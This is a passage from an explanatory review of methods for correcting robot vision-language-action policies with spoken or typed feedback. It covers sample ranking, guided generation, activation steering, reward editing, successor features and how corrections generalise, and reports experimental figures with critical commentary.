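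In a new scene, the model finds the mug and plate again. When the cost exceeds the threshold, the VLA generates several action chunks, a second program predicts where each would move the points, and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The threshold therefore determines how long the correction applies.

Bahety and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on three simulated kitchen tasks, using five to eight corrections per task. Fine-tuning the policy on the same corrections raised success by 40% in the original scenes, but the gains did not carry over to new object positions or new scenes. OopsieRecover's gains did, with a statistically significant lead in both settings. On a task with a coffee mug, it succeeded in 84% of 25 test scenes after eight corrections. Fine-tuning reached 28%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it used the same number of corrections or three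 times as many.

On a real robot arm, with three to six corrections per task, the method completed 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. When only the objects' positions changed, its lead over the unaided policy was not statistically significant.

In another test, the system learned from a single correction to avoid the steam handle of a coffee machine. The researchers then drove the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. However, every trial called for the correction, so the test could not measure how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

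These results warrant caution for three reasons. In simulation, the system predicted the effects of each chunk with the simulator's own physics, so its predictions were more accurate than any real robot's. The system can also add a few simple movements that the policy did not propose, and Bahety and colleagues do not report how often the robot executed one of them. They also did not test the system without the sentence, so it is unclear how much the words contributed beyond the demonstrated movement.

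The paper gives no computing times, but scoring can be slow. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, had π0.5 generate two chunks at a time and compared ways of choosing between them. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, each choice typically took 7.4 seconds, including time for the simulator and the network connection. The robot then executed eight actions, which last 0.4 seconds at 20 actions a second. With GPT-5, each choice took 27.7 seconds.

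The paper's own judge is a small network trained on 100 rollouts per task, each labelled only as a success or failure. It raised the time per choice from 681 to 718 milliseconds. Success on four simulated tasks was 82.3%, compared with 78.8% for a single sample and 77.5% for a random choice between two. Neither general model did better than the small network. The gain of 3.5 points over 600 episodes could be chance, but on a real arm the network raised successes from 67 to 101 out of 150, which is hard to explain by chance. However, this judge doesn't take language as input, so nobody could correct it by speaking.

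*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a system that avoids the delay of calling a language-capable model for every action chunk. It runs the model once, at the start of the episode, to produce a path for the robot. It then compares five sampled chunks with this path in less than a millisecond, and the robot keeps running at 15 actions a second. A spoken correction would presumably need only one more call to the model.

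### Guiding the policy while it generates

Ranking doesn't help if none of the samples goes low enough. Many current policies allow the system to intervene earlier, because they generate a chunk gradually. A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement over several steps, often ten. At each step, the network predicts how the unfinished chunk should change, and guidance adds a small change in the direction that raises the score.

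This follows from the reweighting formula. Taking the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient with respect to the movement gives

∇ log π′(a) = ∇ log π(a) + (1/β) ∇S(a).

Z disappears because it doesn't depend on a. The first term on the right is the direction in which movements become more likely under the base policy, and a diffusion network learns to estimate it in training. The second comes from the score. The match is only approximate, since the score describes finished movements and the system applies it to unfinished ones. If the guidance is too strong, it can also produce movements that the base policy would almost never make.

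People can supply the score without words. Inference-Time Policy Steering accepts a point to reach, a sketched path or a physical nudge to the arm, according to *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026). The sampler then favours movements that match. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns sparse human guidance into a rough draft of a movement, which the policy refines. The user can adjust how closely the result follows the draft by changing how much of the generation process the policy repeats.

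*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write the score. The model divides the task into stages based on the task instruction and the scene. For each stage, it writes a short program that scores a movement by distances and angles between points on the objects. The programs use only operations with a computable gradient, so the system can calculate which direction to change each action.

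VLS combines guidance with selection. It generates a batch of chunks and pushes them apart early so they don't all become the same movement. It then guides each one with the gradient. While doing so, it repeatedly redraws the batch, keeping each chunk with a probability proportional to exp(score), which is the reweighting formula with a temperature of 1. Guidance weakens as the score improves, leaving the fine movements to the policy.

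On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with coloured cubes, a drawer, a switch and a door, VLS succeeded in 94% of attempts at moving cubes and 87% of attempts with the other objects, compared with about 13% and 9% for the unguided policy. Inference-Time Policy Steering did reasonably well with the drawer and door but failed with the cubes, whose positions changed between episodes. When Liu and colleagues switched off the gradient, success fell nearly to zero, so selection alone was not enough for this policy. Switching off the redrawing or the pushing apart lowered success much less.

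The gains were smaller with a VLA. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of π0.5 improved from 23.1% to 38.5% on tasks with altered goals and from 24.3% to 35.1% on tasks with moved objects. On a real arm, it never handled an unfamiliar mug without VLS and scored 40% with it, though this score gives half credit for grasping the right object. Liu and colleagues name computing time as a limitation. Larger batches improved success but slowed the robot down.

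In all these tests, the words came from the task instruction, and no person commented on what the robot was doing. Bahety and colleagues included their own version of VLS in their comparison and found that scores based only on the task description gave too little guidance to prevent errors such as collisions. A human correction might add what the task description leaves out. For example, "put the mug on the tray" doesn't mention the steam handle.

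Some policies generate a chunk as a series of tokens, as a language model does, so there is no unfinished movement to push. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) forces the first few tokens instead. In the policy it uses, early tokens describe the broad shape of a movement and later ones the details. When the user presses a key for "left", the system replaces the first tokens with those for a movement to the left, and the policy generates the rest.

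The robot went to the intended block in 38% of trials with one forced token and in all trials with two. Forcing more than two made its path less direct. In one case, the policy always picked up the wrong block when told to fetch the green cube, but it succeeded every time when a person used key presses to direct it towards the right one. Seven users also tried the system on household tasks. Their help raised the robot's success rate at putting a banana in a drawer and closing it from 10.0% to 72.5%, and raised the share of stages it completed when swapping two sponges from 16.7% to 93.8%.

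Forcing a token sets its probability to 1, whatever probability the policy gave it, so this method can select actions outside the policy's support. The policy still generates the later tokens, which may explain why the robot closed the drawer gently even though the keys had only one speed. The users pressed keys instead of speaking, but a speech system could easily map "left" and "down" to the same six commands.

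### Changing the policy's activations

Some of a VLA's neurons stay connected to words after robot training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, use these neurons to change how a robot moves. In certain layers, the output is a sum

Σ f_i(x) w_i,

where f_i(x) is how active neuron i is for the input x, and w_i is a fixed vector that the neuron contributes. Comparing w_i with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. If many of them concern speed, the neuron joins a group called "fast". To speed up the robot, the system sets f_i to a fixed number α for every neuron in that group and leaves the others alone. This requires no extra training and almost no computing time.

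Häon and colleagues tried it with OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks. The hand moved an average of 28% further with the "fast" group of neurons than with the "slow" group. The effect ranged from a 149% gain to a slight change in the wrong direction in at least one comparison. An "up" group raised the hand much more when the researchers changed late layers than when they changed early ones. These figures describe how the hand moved, and faster or higher movement doesn't necessarily mean more success.

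The tests on a real arm used a version of π0 fine-tuned on recordings in which the robot carried a toy at different heights or speeds, with instructions that didn't mention the difference. This gave the policy both high and low movements, and the method needs both to be able to select one.

Makowski and colleagues repeated the neuron experiment with a navigation policy that outputs arrow symbols instead of words. Activating neurons for "left" and suppressing those for "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. The test covered only five episodes, but it suggests that words can still influence movement somewhat even when the policy no longer outputs them.

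They also took a policy's activations at moments when it reasoned in writing before moving, and subtracted its average activations at moments when it didn't. Steering the network by adding this difference made the policy reason more often. With an unfamiliar camera, it reasoned before 3% of its decisions without steering and 90% or more with strong steering. Random changes to the activations didn't have this effect. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%.

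That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the second figure includes the successes from the first stage and so could not have been lower than the first. The robot first tried without steering, and an operator switched steering on only after it failed. The percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 successes at first and another 16 among the 27 failures once steering was on. Some of those 16 might also have succeeded on a second try without steering. The operator only signaled when to start steering and gave no verbal advice.

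A single neuron often helps represent several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for only one concept. Gökmen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Swann and others that finds such features in VLAs and uses them for steering. Häon and colleagues decided against the technique because it needs a lot of data and the features depend on the dataset. The features also come without names. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them to compare robot models, not to steer them, and people had to inspect a sample by hand before a program could sort the rest. A system that takes spoken corrections would need a similar step to connect "further down" with the right feature.

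Gökmen and colleagues train 64 steering directions without using any names. Each direction is a fixed set of numbers that the system can add to a policy's activations at every generation step. Training uses existing unlabeled recordings and rewards a direction for having the same effect in different scenes and a different effect from the other 63. Afterwards, they measure how far each direction moves the hand.

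At run time, the system receives a target position and computes the movement d that would take the hand from where the policy is heading to the target. The faster version picks the direction whose measured effect m is closest in angle to d, and applies it with strength d·m/|m|². Suppose the hand has to go three centimetres lower, so d = (0, 0, −3), and the chosen direction moves it by m = (1, 0, −2). The strength is 6/5, or 1.2, which moves the hand by (1.2, 0, −2.4) and leaves it about 1.3 centimetres from the target. A slower version combines all 64 directions and improves the mix in two steps.

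On 62 simulated tasks that π0.5 mostly fails, steering raised the success rate from 5.3% to 17.4% with the faster version and 20.6% with the slower one. On a real arm, π0.5 scored 32% by itself and 79% with steering, counting partial successes as half. Sampling alone would not have achieved this. In one scene, the instruction asked for the butter at the front, and the policy picked up something else with all 32 random seeds. With steering, it picked up the right butter with 26 of them.

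Another option is to search for better starting noise, since every chunk the policy can generate comes from some noise. In a smaller comparison on the same 62 tasks, 100 steps of search reached 15.6% success but took 9.8 seconds per chunk, while the slower version of the steering method reached 19.9% in about half a second. Starting noise has little influence on a confident policy because the network turns nearly all starting points into the same movement. The steering method changes the movement directly during the last few steps of generation.

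### Where did the guidance come from?

Most of these methods could in principle take a spoken correction, but few of the experiments used one. The times in the table come from different computers, so they show only how much time each method adds to its own base policy.

| Method | Guidance in the experiments | Computing time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| OopsieRecover, by Bahety and colleagues | A person's sentence and demonstrated movement | Not reported |
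| Small trained judge, by Hsieh and colleagues | Outcomes of earlier rollouts | 0.72 s, up from 0.68 s |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge, by Hsieh and colleagues | The task instruction, images and recent actions | 7.4 s, up from 0.68 s |
| VLS, by Liu and colleagues | Scores that a model wrote from the task instruction | Grows with the number of samples |
| Forced tokens, by Chan and Kao | Key presses | No additional model to run |
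| Groups of neurons, by Häon and colleagues | Single words that the researchers matched to neurons | Almost no change |
| Steering directions, by Gökmen and colleagues | A position from a click, key presses, a model or the simulator | 0.34 to 0.52 s, up from 0.15 s |

Only OopsieRecover used people's own sentences about what had gone wrong, and it also required them to demonstrate the correction. The evidence is better for the second half of the process, steering the policy toward a score or target that the system already has. In their simulated tests, Gökmen and colleagues took the targets from the simulator, which records the exact position of every object. If a user said "the butter at the front", a vision-language model would have to find it, and a wrong target would send the arm to the wrong place.

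### Does the policy have more skills than it shows?

If reweighting can't add new movements, its value depends on what the policy has already learned. Gökmen and colleagues argue that generalist policies "hold more skills than their default behavior shows". They also prove that the support limit applies to their own method. Steering multiplies the probability of each chunk by a finite factor, so a chunk with zero probability stays at zero. The proof assumes a continuous generation process and a steering strength chosen in advance. It doesn't strictly cover the real policy, which takes ten separate steps, or the slower version, which adjusts the strength to the noise.

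The limit also excludes very little. A flow policy smoothly transforms Gaussian noise, which can take any value, so hardly any movement has a probability of exactly zero. In practice, what matters is how small a probability steering can overcome. In a check on π0.5, steering typically changed a chunk's probability by a factor of around 10⁷²⁷. No feasible amount of sampling would have produced these chunks. They are mathematically within the policy's support, but it is a stretch to say the policy would already do them in that scene.

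The argument is more convincing across scenes. The probability of an action depends on what the policy observes, so a policy may almost never reach for the back of the table in one scene and do so routinely in another. Gökmen and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which a policy had only ever reached for the nearer of two objects. When asked for the farther one, it almost never succeeded, even with the best of 1,024 samples. It had reached the same place in training, when the nearer object was there. Two steps of adjustment to the steering directions raised success to 88%. Methods that change the policy's activations can draw on skills it uses in other scenes, while ranking can only choose among the actions it proposes in the current one.

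Gökmen and colleagues also tested an ordinary controller that moved the hand straight to the target and returned control to π0.5 when it was within eight centimetres. This succeeded on 16.7% of attempts at the 62 hard tasks, not far below the 20.6% for steering. On those tasks, the policy could apparently already grasp and place the objects, and mostly needed help getting to the right one. On LIBERO-PRO, though, the straight movement reached only 36.6%, compared with 58.9% for the unaided policy and 63.8% for steering, so the policy's own way of approaching objects and avoiding obstacles is worth keeping.

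But even with an exact target, steering failed on about four in five attempts at the hard tasks. It also lowered success where the policy was already good, from 86.5% to 73.2% when LIBERO-PRO changed only the appearance of objects, and from 96.4% to 84.1% when it changed only the wording of instructions. A person who gives feedback only when the robot is failing would avoid some of this loss. The directions control only the position of the hand, so they could help with "further down" but not with "tilt it a little" or "hold it more gently".

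## Can the sentence change the goal and leave the policy to follow?

The instruction "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" applies to every path a robot arm could take across the table, wherever the laptop is, but it gives no direction or distance. Such an instruction is hard to turn into a push on the arm but fairly easy to turn into a change in the robot's reward, from which the robot can work out new behaviour.

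Most methods of this kind write the reward as a weighted sum. Designers choose a list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, and give each one a weight. The reward for a whole trajectory τ is

R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … = θ·Φ(τ),

where Φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along the way and θ_i is its weight. Suppose the features are progress towards the goal and nearness to the laptop. A robot with weights (1, 0) ignores the laptop. With weights (1, −2), it will give up as much as two units of progress to avoid one unit of nearness. The sentence only has to change the second number.

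An ordinary trained policy does not respond to a change in the reward. Training used the old reward to set the network's weights, but the finished policy has no input for a reward, and one that learned by imitation never had a reward. Turning the new reward into movement requires a planner, which computes behaviour while the robot runs, or a family of policies trained in advance for many possible rewards. Otherwise the policy needs more training, as with the adapters of Tcheng and Zhu.

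### Adding a cost to a planner

In model predictive control, a planner uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict the results of many action sequences. It picks the sequence with the highest reward or lowest cost, executes the first part of it, and then plans again.

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) turns each sentence into a new cost and adds it to the planner's existing costs, which measure the distance to the goal and penalise collisions and impossible joint positions. A neural network takes the sentence, an overhead image and the position of the robot's hand, and outputs a map of costs over the table and a mask that marks where those costs apply.

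The mask also determines how long the sentence applies. For "stay away from the bottle", the mask covers the whole table, and the system keeps the new cost permanently. For "go to the left of the bottle", the mask covers only a path to that spot, and the system suspends the original goal until the hand arrives.

In simulation, the planner alone got stuck in 6.4% of cases. It searched only for nearby improvements, so an obstacle could trap it even though it had the goal's exact coordinates. One sentence of feedback got the robot to the goal in 81% of these cases, and a second sentence raised this to 93%.

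Sharma and colleagues also removed the coordinates, so the planner had to rely on the sentence alone. The overall success rate was 69%, but it varied widely by type of sentence. It was 100% for changes of speed, 95% for "stay away", 45% for "left of" and 20% for "behind". To avoid an object, the system only has to find it, while "behind" also depends on where the robot is.

On a real robot arm, the system handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 new objects. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) points out that the system's cost maps are two-dimensional, which causes difficulties in three-dimensional scenes. A flat map cannot distinguish a cup high above the laptop from one just above it.

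A general language model can set the reward without a specially trained network. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of simple reward terms. Each penalises the difference between a quantity and its target, such as h − ψ for body height, where h is the robot's height and ψ is the target. GPT-4 first expands the user's request into a detailed description of the motion, then writes code that sets the targets and weights. A planner then searches for actions that maximise the resulting reward.

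After the instruction "lift its front right paw", the language model can handle the correction "lift it even higher" by raising one target, the paw's height. It still has to estimate how much higher, but the planner keeps moving the paw towards the new height, whereas a policy may undo an added push.

Yu and colleagues tested their system on 17 tasks, using a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. It reliably handled about 90% of them, compared with 50% for a language model that could only combine ready-made skills. In one demonstration, a user gave four successive instructions to teach the four-legged robot to moonwalk on its hind legs. The system could not handle rewards that change over time, and Yu and colleagues expect trouble with behaviors that are hard to describe in words, such as walking gracefully.

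The planner also needs an accurate model of the world. To control a real arm, the system had to detect the objects and reconstruct the scene in a simulator. The planner produced some movements that were too fast and complex for the hardware, so Yu and colleagues added a reward term for steady motion. Both systems use a planner in place of a trained policy, so they do not change an existing policy's behavior and cannot use the skills it has learned.

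### Editing what the reward measures

A reward can also lack the feature that the speaker cares about. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses corrections to edit the list of features and demonstrations to set their weights. This division makes sense because a demonstrated path around a laptop could mean that the person wants to avoid laptops, metal objects or that side of the table. The words can settle which feature matters, and the demonstrations then show how much it matters compared with the others.

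FLEX assumes that people usually demonstrate good paths but sometimes make mistakes. It models the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to exp(θ·Φ(τ)), and the robot searches for weights θ that make the demonstrations likely.

For each correction, a language model performs three operations in a fixed order:

- ADD checks whether the existing features can explain the correction. If they can't, the model proposes a new feature and writes code to measure it.
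- GENERALIZE looks for the purpose behind the correction and broadens features to match it. Distance to the laptop may become distance to any electronic device.
- MASK checks each feature in turn and removes those that no longer matter.

The paper follows a robot with a full cup of coffee through five scenes. In the first, the only other object is a bowl. The user wrongly thinks the bowl matters and says "Go near the bowl", so ADD creates a bowl feature. In the second, a laptop appears and the user says "Don't spill on my laptop", which adds a laptop feature. In the third, the bowl is next to the laptop and draws the robot towards the laptop, until the user says "Wait, ignore the bowl now" and MASK removes the bowl feature.

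In the fourth scene, a phone lies beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, which satisfies the user, but it has no feature for phones and avoids this one only because of the laptop. In the fifth scene, the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee towards the phone. When the user says "Don't spill on my phone too", GENERALIZE replaces the laptop feature with one for electronics.

The language model can make this step because people have written so much about ruined devices. *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) quotes Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, as saying that such models learn that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working". This general knowledge helps less with unusual preferences. It can also lead the model to apply a correction too broadly, as language models sometimes do with verbal feedback about their own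 answers.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE only adds features. MFE starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones. USF has the language model write a complete new list in one step. The table shows the results on a small grid, averaged over five random layouts. A score of 1 is the reward of the best possible path, and 0 is that of the worst.

| Edits the scene called for | ALGAE | MFE | USF | FLEX |
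|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these scenes around FLEX's operations, so methods with only one operation predictably did worse. The comparison with USF is more informative because USF could make any edit. Its scores varied widely, and it did worst on the simplest task.

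In separate trials, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of cases, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If the errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one error. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm or that a later operation repairs them.

FLEX learned the right reward after one or two of a series of five corrections to a simulated arm, and kept it. The other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. Twelve people then typed their own corrections, again in simulation because some of the other methods moved the arm erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted side effects. Its lead over MFE was significant only for understanding their intent. When the researchers combined these people's sentences with experts' demonstrations on a real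 arm, FLEX learned the reward by the end of the series.

The researchers assigned participants a preference to work towards, so the study doesn't show how well FLEX learns what people themselves want. Surprisingly, FLEX also ignores the words "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop", because only demonstrations can change its weights.

### Policies prepared for future rewards

A planner must predict the future every time it acts. With successor features, an agent instead learns in advance what each of several policies leads to, and stores the result in a form that works for any reward weights.

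Suppose the reward in state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w their weights. If the robot takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, its successor features are the discounted total of the features it can expect to collect:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The value of the action is the discounted total of the rewards. Every reward uses the same weights, so they can be moved outside the expectation:

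Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t)] = w·ψ^π(s, a).

Learning ψ is the slow part, but ψ does not depend on the reward weights w. When a sentence changes w, a single multiplication gives the policy's value under the new reward.

The robot might have two policies for carrying the coffee. Policy A goes straight across the table and has expected features of 10 for progress and 4 for nearness to the laptop. Policy B takes a longer way round and has 8 and 1. With weights (1, 0) on these features, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, so the robot uses A. After "keep away from my laptop", the weights become (1, −2). A is now worth 10 − 8 = 2 and B is worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the robot switches to B without any training.

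The exact penalty hardly matters here. With a penalty of c, A is worth 10 − 4c and B is worth 8 − c, so the robot chooses B whenever c is more than 2/3. A larger family of policies would make the robot's choice more sensitive to the weights, but it would also give the robot more ways to satisfy the speaker.

The robot can also do better than following one policy for the whole trip by using generalised policy improvement. In each state, it compares the value of w·ψ for every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the trip has two moves. In the first, far from the laptop, A collects (6, 0) and B collects (4, 0), and both end in the same place. In the second, A collects (4, 4) and B collects (4, 1). Making A's first move and then following B gives (10, 1), which is worth 8. The robot therefore moves fast at first and carefully near the laptop, which neither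 policy does alone.

If the successor features are accurate, the resulting policy is never worse than the best policy in the set. Taking the robot's chosen first action and then following the policy that gave it the highest value is worth at least as much as following any one policy throughout. Choosing the same way at later steps cannot lower the value.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning extends this to a continuous family of policies. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how one network can represent a policy π_z for every vector z, each trained to do well under the reward weights z. The network learns from recorded behaviour without rewards. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that, given a new reward, the system finds the z for which φ(s)·z comes closest to that reward, and π_z can act at once.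 Researchers call such systems behavioural foundation models, and according to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), they now extend to controlling humanoid robots.

The features limit what such a system can do. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) explains that an optimal policy is guaranteed only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. If no feature responds to the laptop, the system can only find the nearest substitute, such as keeping to the right because the laptop was usually on the left. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the approach to goals that no weighted sum can express, though in practice it still covers only some of the possible policies.

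An ordinary VLA has no such family. Engineers could estimate successor features for a VLA, but they could use w·ψ only to rank its samples, as with other language-derived scores.

### From a sentence to a prepared policy

These systems still need rewards, which a single sentence from a person doesn't supply. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) notes that current methods expect a dataset of states with a reward for each. Bagot proposes that the agent collect this information itself by trying out policies from the family and observing which ones earn reward. This avoids the need for a dataset, but something still has to produce a reward at each step.

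*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses video to turn a sentence into a policy. A video model generates a short clip of what the sentence describes. For each frame, the system finds the most similar image in the agent's recorded experience. This gives a list of states that the agent should visit, and the system then needs a policy that visits them.

The system rewards each state by how common it is in the clip compared with the agent's past experience, so states that appear often in the clip but that the agent rarely visited earn the most. With this reward, z is the average of φ(s) over the states on the list, so nothing has to be trained after the person speaks.

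Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions, such as "do lunges" and "walk using three legs", with four simulated bodies. GPT-4o compared videos of each result with those of a baseline policy and preferred RLZero's in 83.2% of cases. The strongest competitor, GenRL, reached 76.8%. With five attempts per instruction, RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96, a difference that could easily be chance. RLZero was clearly faster, taking about 25 seconds per instruction, while GenRL had to train for three to five hours.

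The video model could not generate accurate clips for some requests, including "raise hand while standing in place". The image search sometimes confused body parts of similar shape, such as the head and legs of a simple walking figure. People can see these errors by looking at the clip and the matched images, which is an advantage of the method.

The instructions described whole behaviours and did not correct one already under way. A correction such as "The same, but keep your head down" would require a new clip. Prohibitions would be harder still, because a video of a robot avoiding a laptop shows one safe path, and a robot that imitates it may copy the path without learning to avoid the laptop.

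### Which reward did the speaker mean?

Any sentence is consistent with many reward functions. "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" could apply only to laptops or to anything expensive. It may apply only when the cup is full, and it doesn't specify how long a detour the speaker would accept. Different rewards can also lead to the same path. If a phone lies beside the laptop, for example, a robot that avoids only laptops may take the same path as one that avoids anything expensive. Good behaviour in one scene therefore doesn't prove that the robot has understood the instruction.

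A system can reduce this uncertainty by treating each remark as evidence about the weights and combining it with earlier remarks. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) studied how people give such evidence. In the study, 104 pairs played a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and sent messages after each of ten rounds.

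About 63% of rounds included an evaluation from the players, such as "Not a good move", and 34% included a description, such as "I think Yellow is bad". Only 6% included a statement of what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". A system that accepts only commands would therefore miss most of the players' feedback.

The researchers' model reduces each remark to a sentiment score ζ and a list of features f, and assumes ζ is roughly f·w, where w holds the unknown weight of each feature. For "I think Yellow is bad", f is yellow. For "Good job", f is everything the robot just collected. If the robot collected both pink squares and pink circles, the model raises the weights for both, and only later remarks can separate them.

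A second version of the model adds two assumptions about conversation. If a remark mentions a feature without a clear sentiment, as in "pink circles", the model treats it as approval. It also gradually lowers the weights of features the person does not mention. When 148 new participants taught the models, this version averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for the simpler one. Human learners averaged 44.3%, though they had the advantage of seeing their score.

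A single sentiment score is too coarse for a remark like "the start is good, but the end is bad". In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) use a language model to assign rewards to the states that a remark describes. They tested this with 26 people who guided an agent along a hidden path on a grid. When people were told how to phrase their feedback, the agent did better than with sentiment scores or with choices between two paths. On a small grid, the agent can recalculate the best path, but in larger environments this method trains the policy again after each round of feedback.

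Comparisons such as "slower than that" can help with amounts, because they let a person correct one feature relative to the last attempt without stating a number. If the right speed is somewhere between 0 and 40 centimetres a second, the robot can try 20, then move to the middle of the remaining range after each "slower" or "faster". After five consistent answers, the remaining range is 1.25 centimetres a second wide.

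*Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to represent sentences and trajectories in the same space. If trajectory B is faster than trajectory A, the vector for "move faster" should point from A towards B. After training on 19,110 pairs of simulated arm movements, the networks matched new sentences to new pairs with an accuracy of about 86 to 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Simulated users could improve a movement step by step with remarks like "move faster". However, the system only picked from 22 stored movements, and no real people took part.

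A physical correction can also resolve some of the ambiguity. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the user speaks while nudging a robot or turning the steering wheel of a simulated car. If a driver steers away from a traffic cone and leaves the centre of the lane, the movement alone might mean that the driver dislikes the centre of the lane, but saying "Stay away from the cones" rules this out.

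A language model marks the features that the remark concerns, suggests a change μ in the weight of each one, and rates its confidence. The new weight of a feature is

θ_new = θ + v(σ²ΔΦ + μ)/(σ² + v).

Here ΔΦ is how much the physical correction changed the feature. The number v is large for features the remark concerns and small for the others, and σ² is small when the language model is confident.

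With v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the weight changes by 0.09ΔΦ + 0.91μ, so most of the change comes from the words. For a vague remark such as "Be careful", σ² might be 9, which makes the change 0.9ΔΦ + 0.1μ, mostly from the steering. For the position in the lane, which the driver did not mention, v might be 0.01, so its weight would hardly change. The planner then computes a new path from the updated weights.

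In simulation, Abi Nader and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones. For an arm, the error was 0.044 with words and movement, 0.102 with movement alone, and 0.043 when the update used only the language model's suggestions. The paper's summary reports a reduction of over 70% compared with the baselines, but for the arm, adding words to movement reduced the error by only about 56%. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the error fell by 87%, from 0.594 to 0.076.

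The combined method had a clearer advantage with real users. Fifteen people without special experience taught the simulated car to drive in a set way, and the combined method learned significantly more accurate weights than either movement or language alone. They also preferred it, though they did not find it significantly easier to use. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any of the car's features, so their steering had to supply the missing information. One person said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, and the system avoided a large change in the wrong direction. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model inferred the intended word from the scene.

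In a separate pilot study with 12 experts and a robot arm, the language model's suggestions alone worked about as well as the combination, but the model still had information about the person's movement. When Abi Nader and colleagues removed that information in simulation, performance dropped. Their evidence therefore supports speaking while physically correcting the robot more than it supports speech alone. Each correction also took about three to six seconds to process, which is too long to avoid a cone that is already close.

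### Sentences that forbid something

"Never bring hot coffee near the laptop" is stronger than a preference, but a weighted sum treats it as one more penalty. Suppose a third policy, C, takes a very fast route past the laptop, which gives it features (20, 4). With weights (1, −2), C scores 12 and the careful policy B scores 6. The robot would go near the laptop because the extra progress outweighs the penalty.

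With a hard constraint, the system instead discards every option with a nearness above, say, 1, and then picks the remaining option with the most progress. C is excluded no matter how fast it is. If no option meets the limit, the robot has to stop or ask for help, which may be what the speaker wants for boiling water but not for a cold drink. The system therefore has to work out from the sentence both what to avoid and how strictly the speaker wants it avoided.

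Sharma and colleagues' system turns "stay away" sentences into costs of the weaker kind, even though it keeps them permanently. The planner adds them to its other costs, so a strong enough pull towards the goal could still bring the robot close to the object. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* cites 2025 work by Santos and others that uses language to update a robot's safety constraints while the robot is in use.

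Users need a way to remove permanent rules, because the system may have misheard or the situation may have changed. FLEX's MASK operation provides one, but its 3.8% error rate is worrying if the feature it removes is the one that protects the laptop. Gradually lowering the weights of unmentioned features, as in the study by Sumers and colleagues, would also be risky, because people rarely repeat a prohibition that the robot is already obeying. The prohibition could then lose its weight while it still matters. A safer design would store prohibitions separately and remove them only when a person explicitly says so.

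## Can a correction be made to last without spreading too far?

Suppose a robot picks up a mug of hot tea by the rim and a person says "Hold it by the handle". If the robot takes the next mug by the rim, the correction has not lasted. If it holds a mug by the handle when passing it to someone, who then has to take the hot side, it has applied the correction where the speaker did not intend it. Researchers call this second error over-generalisation.

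A system can easily avoid over-generalising by storing no corrections, or avoid forgetting by applying every correction everywhere. A fair test therefore needs some new situations where the correction should apply and others where it should not, and few robot experiments include both.

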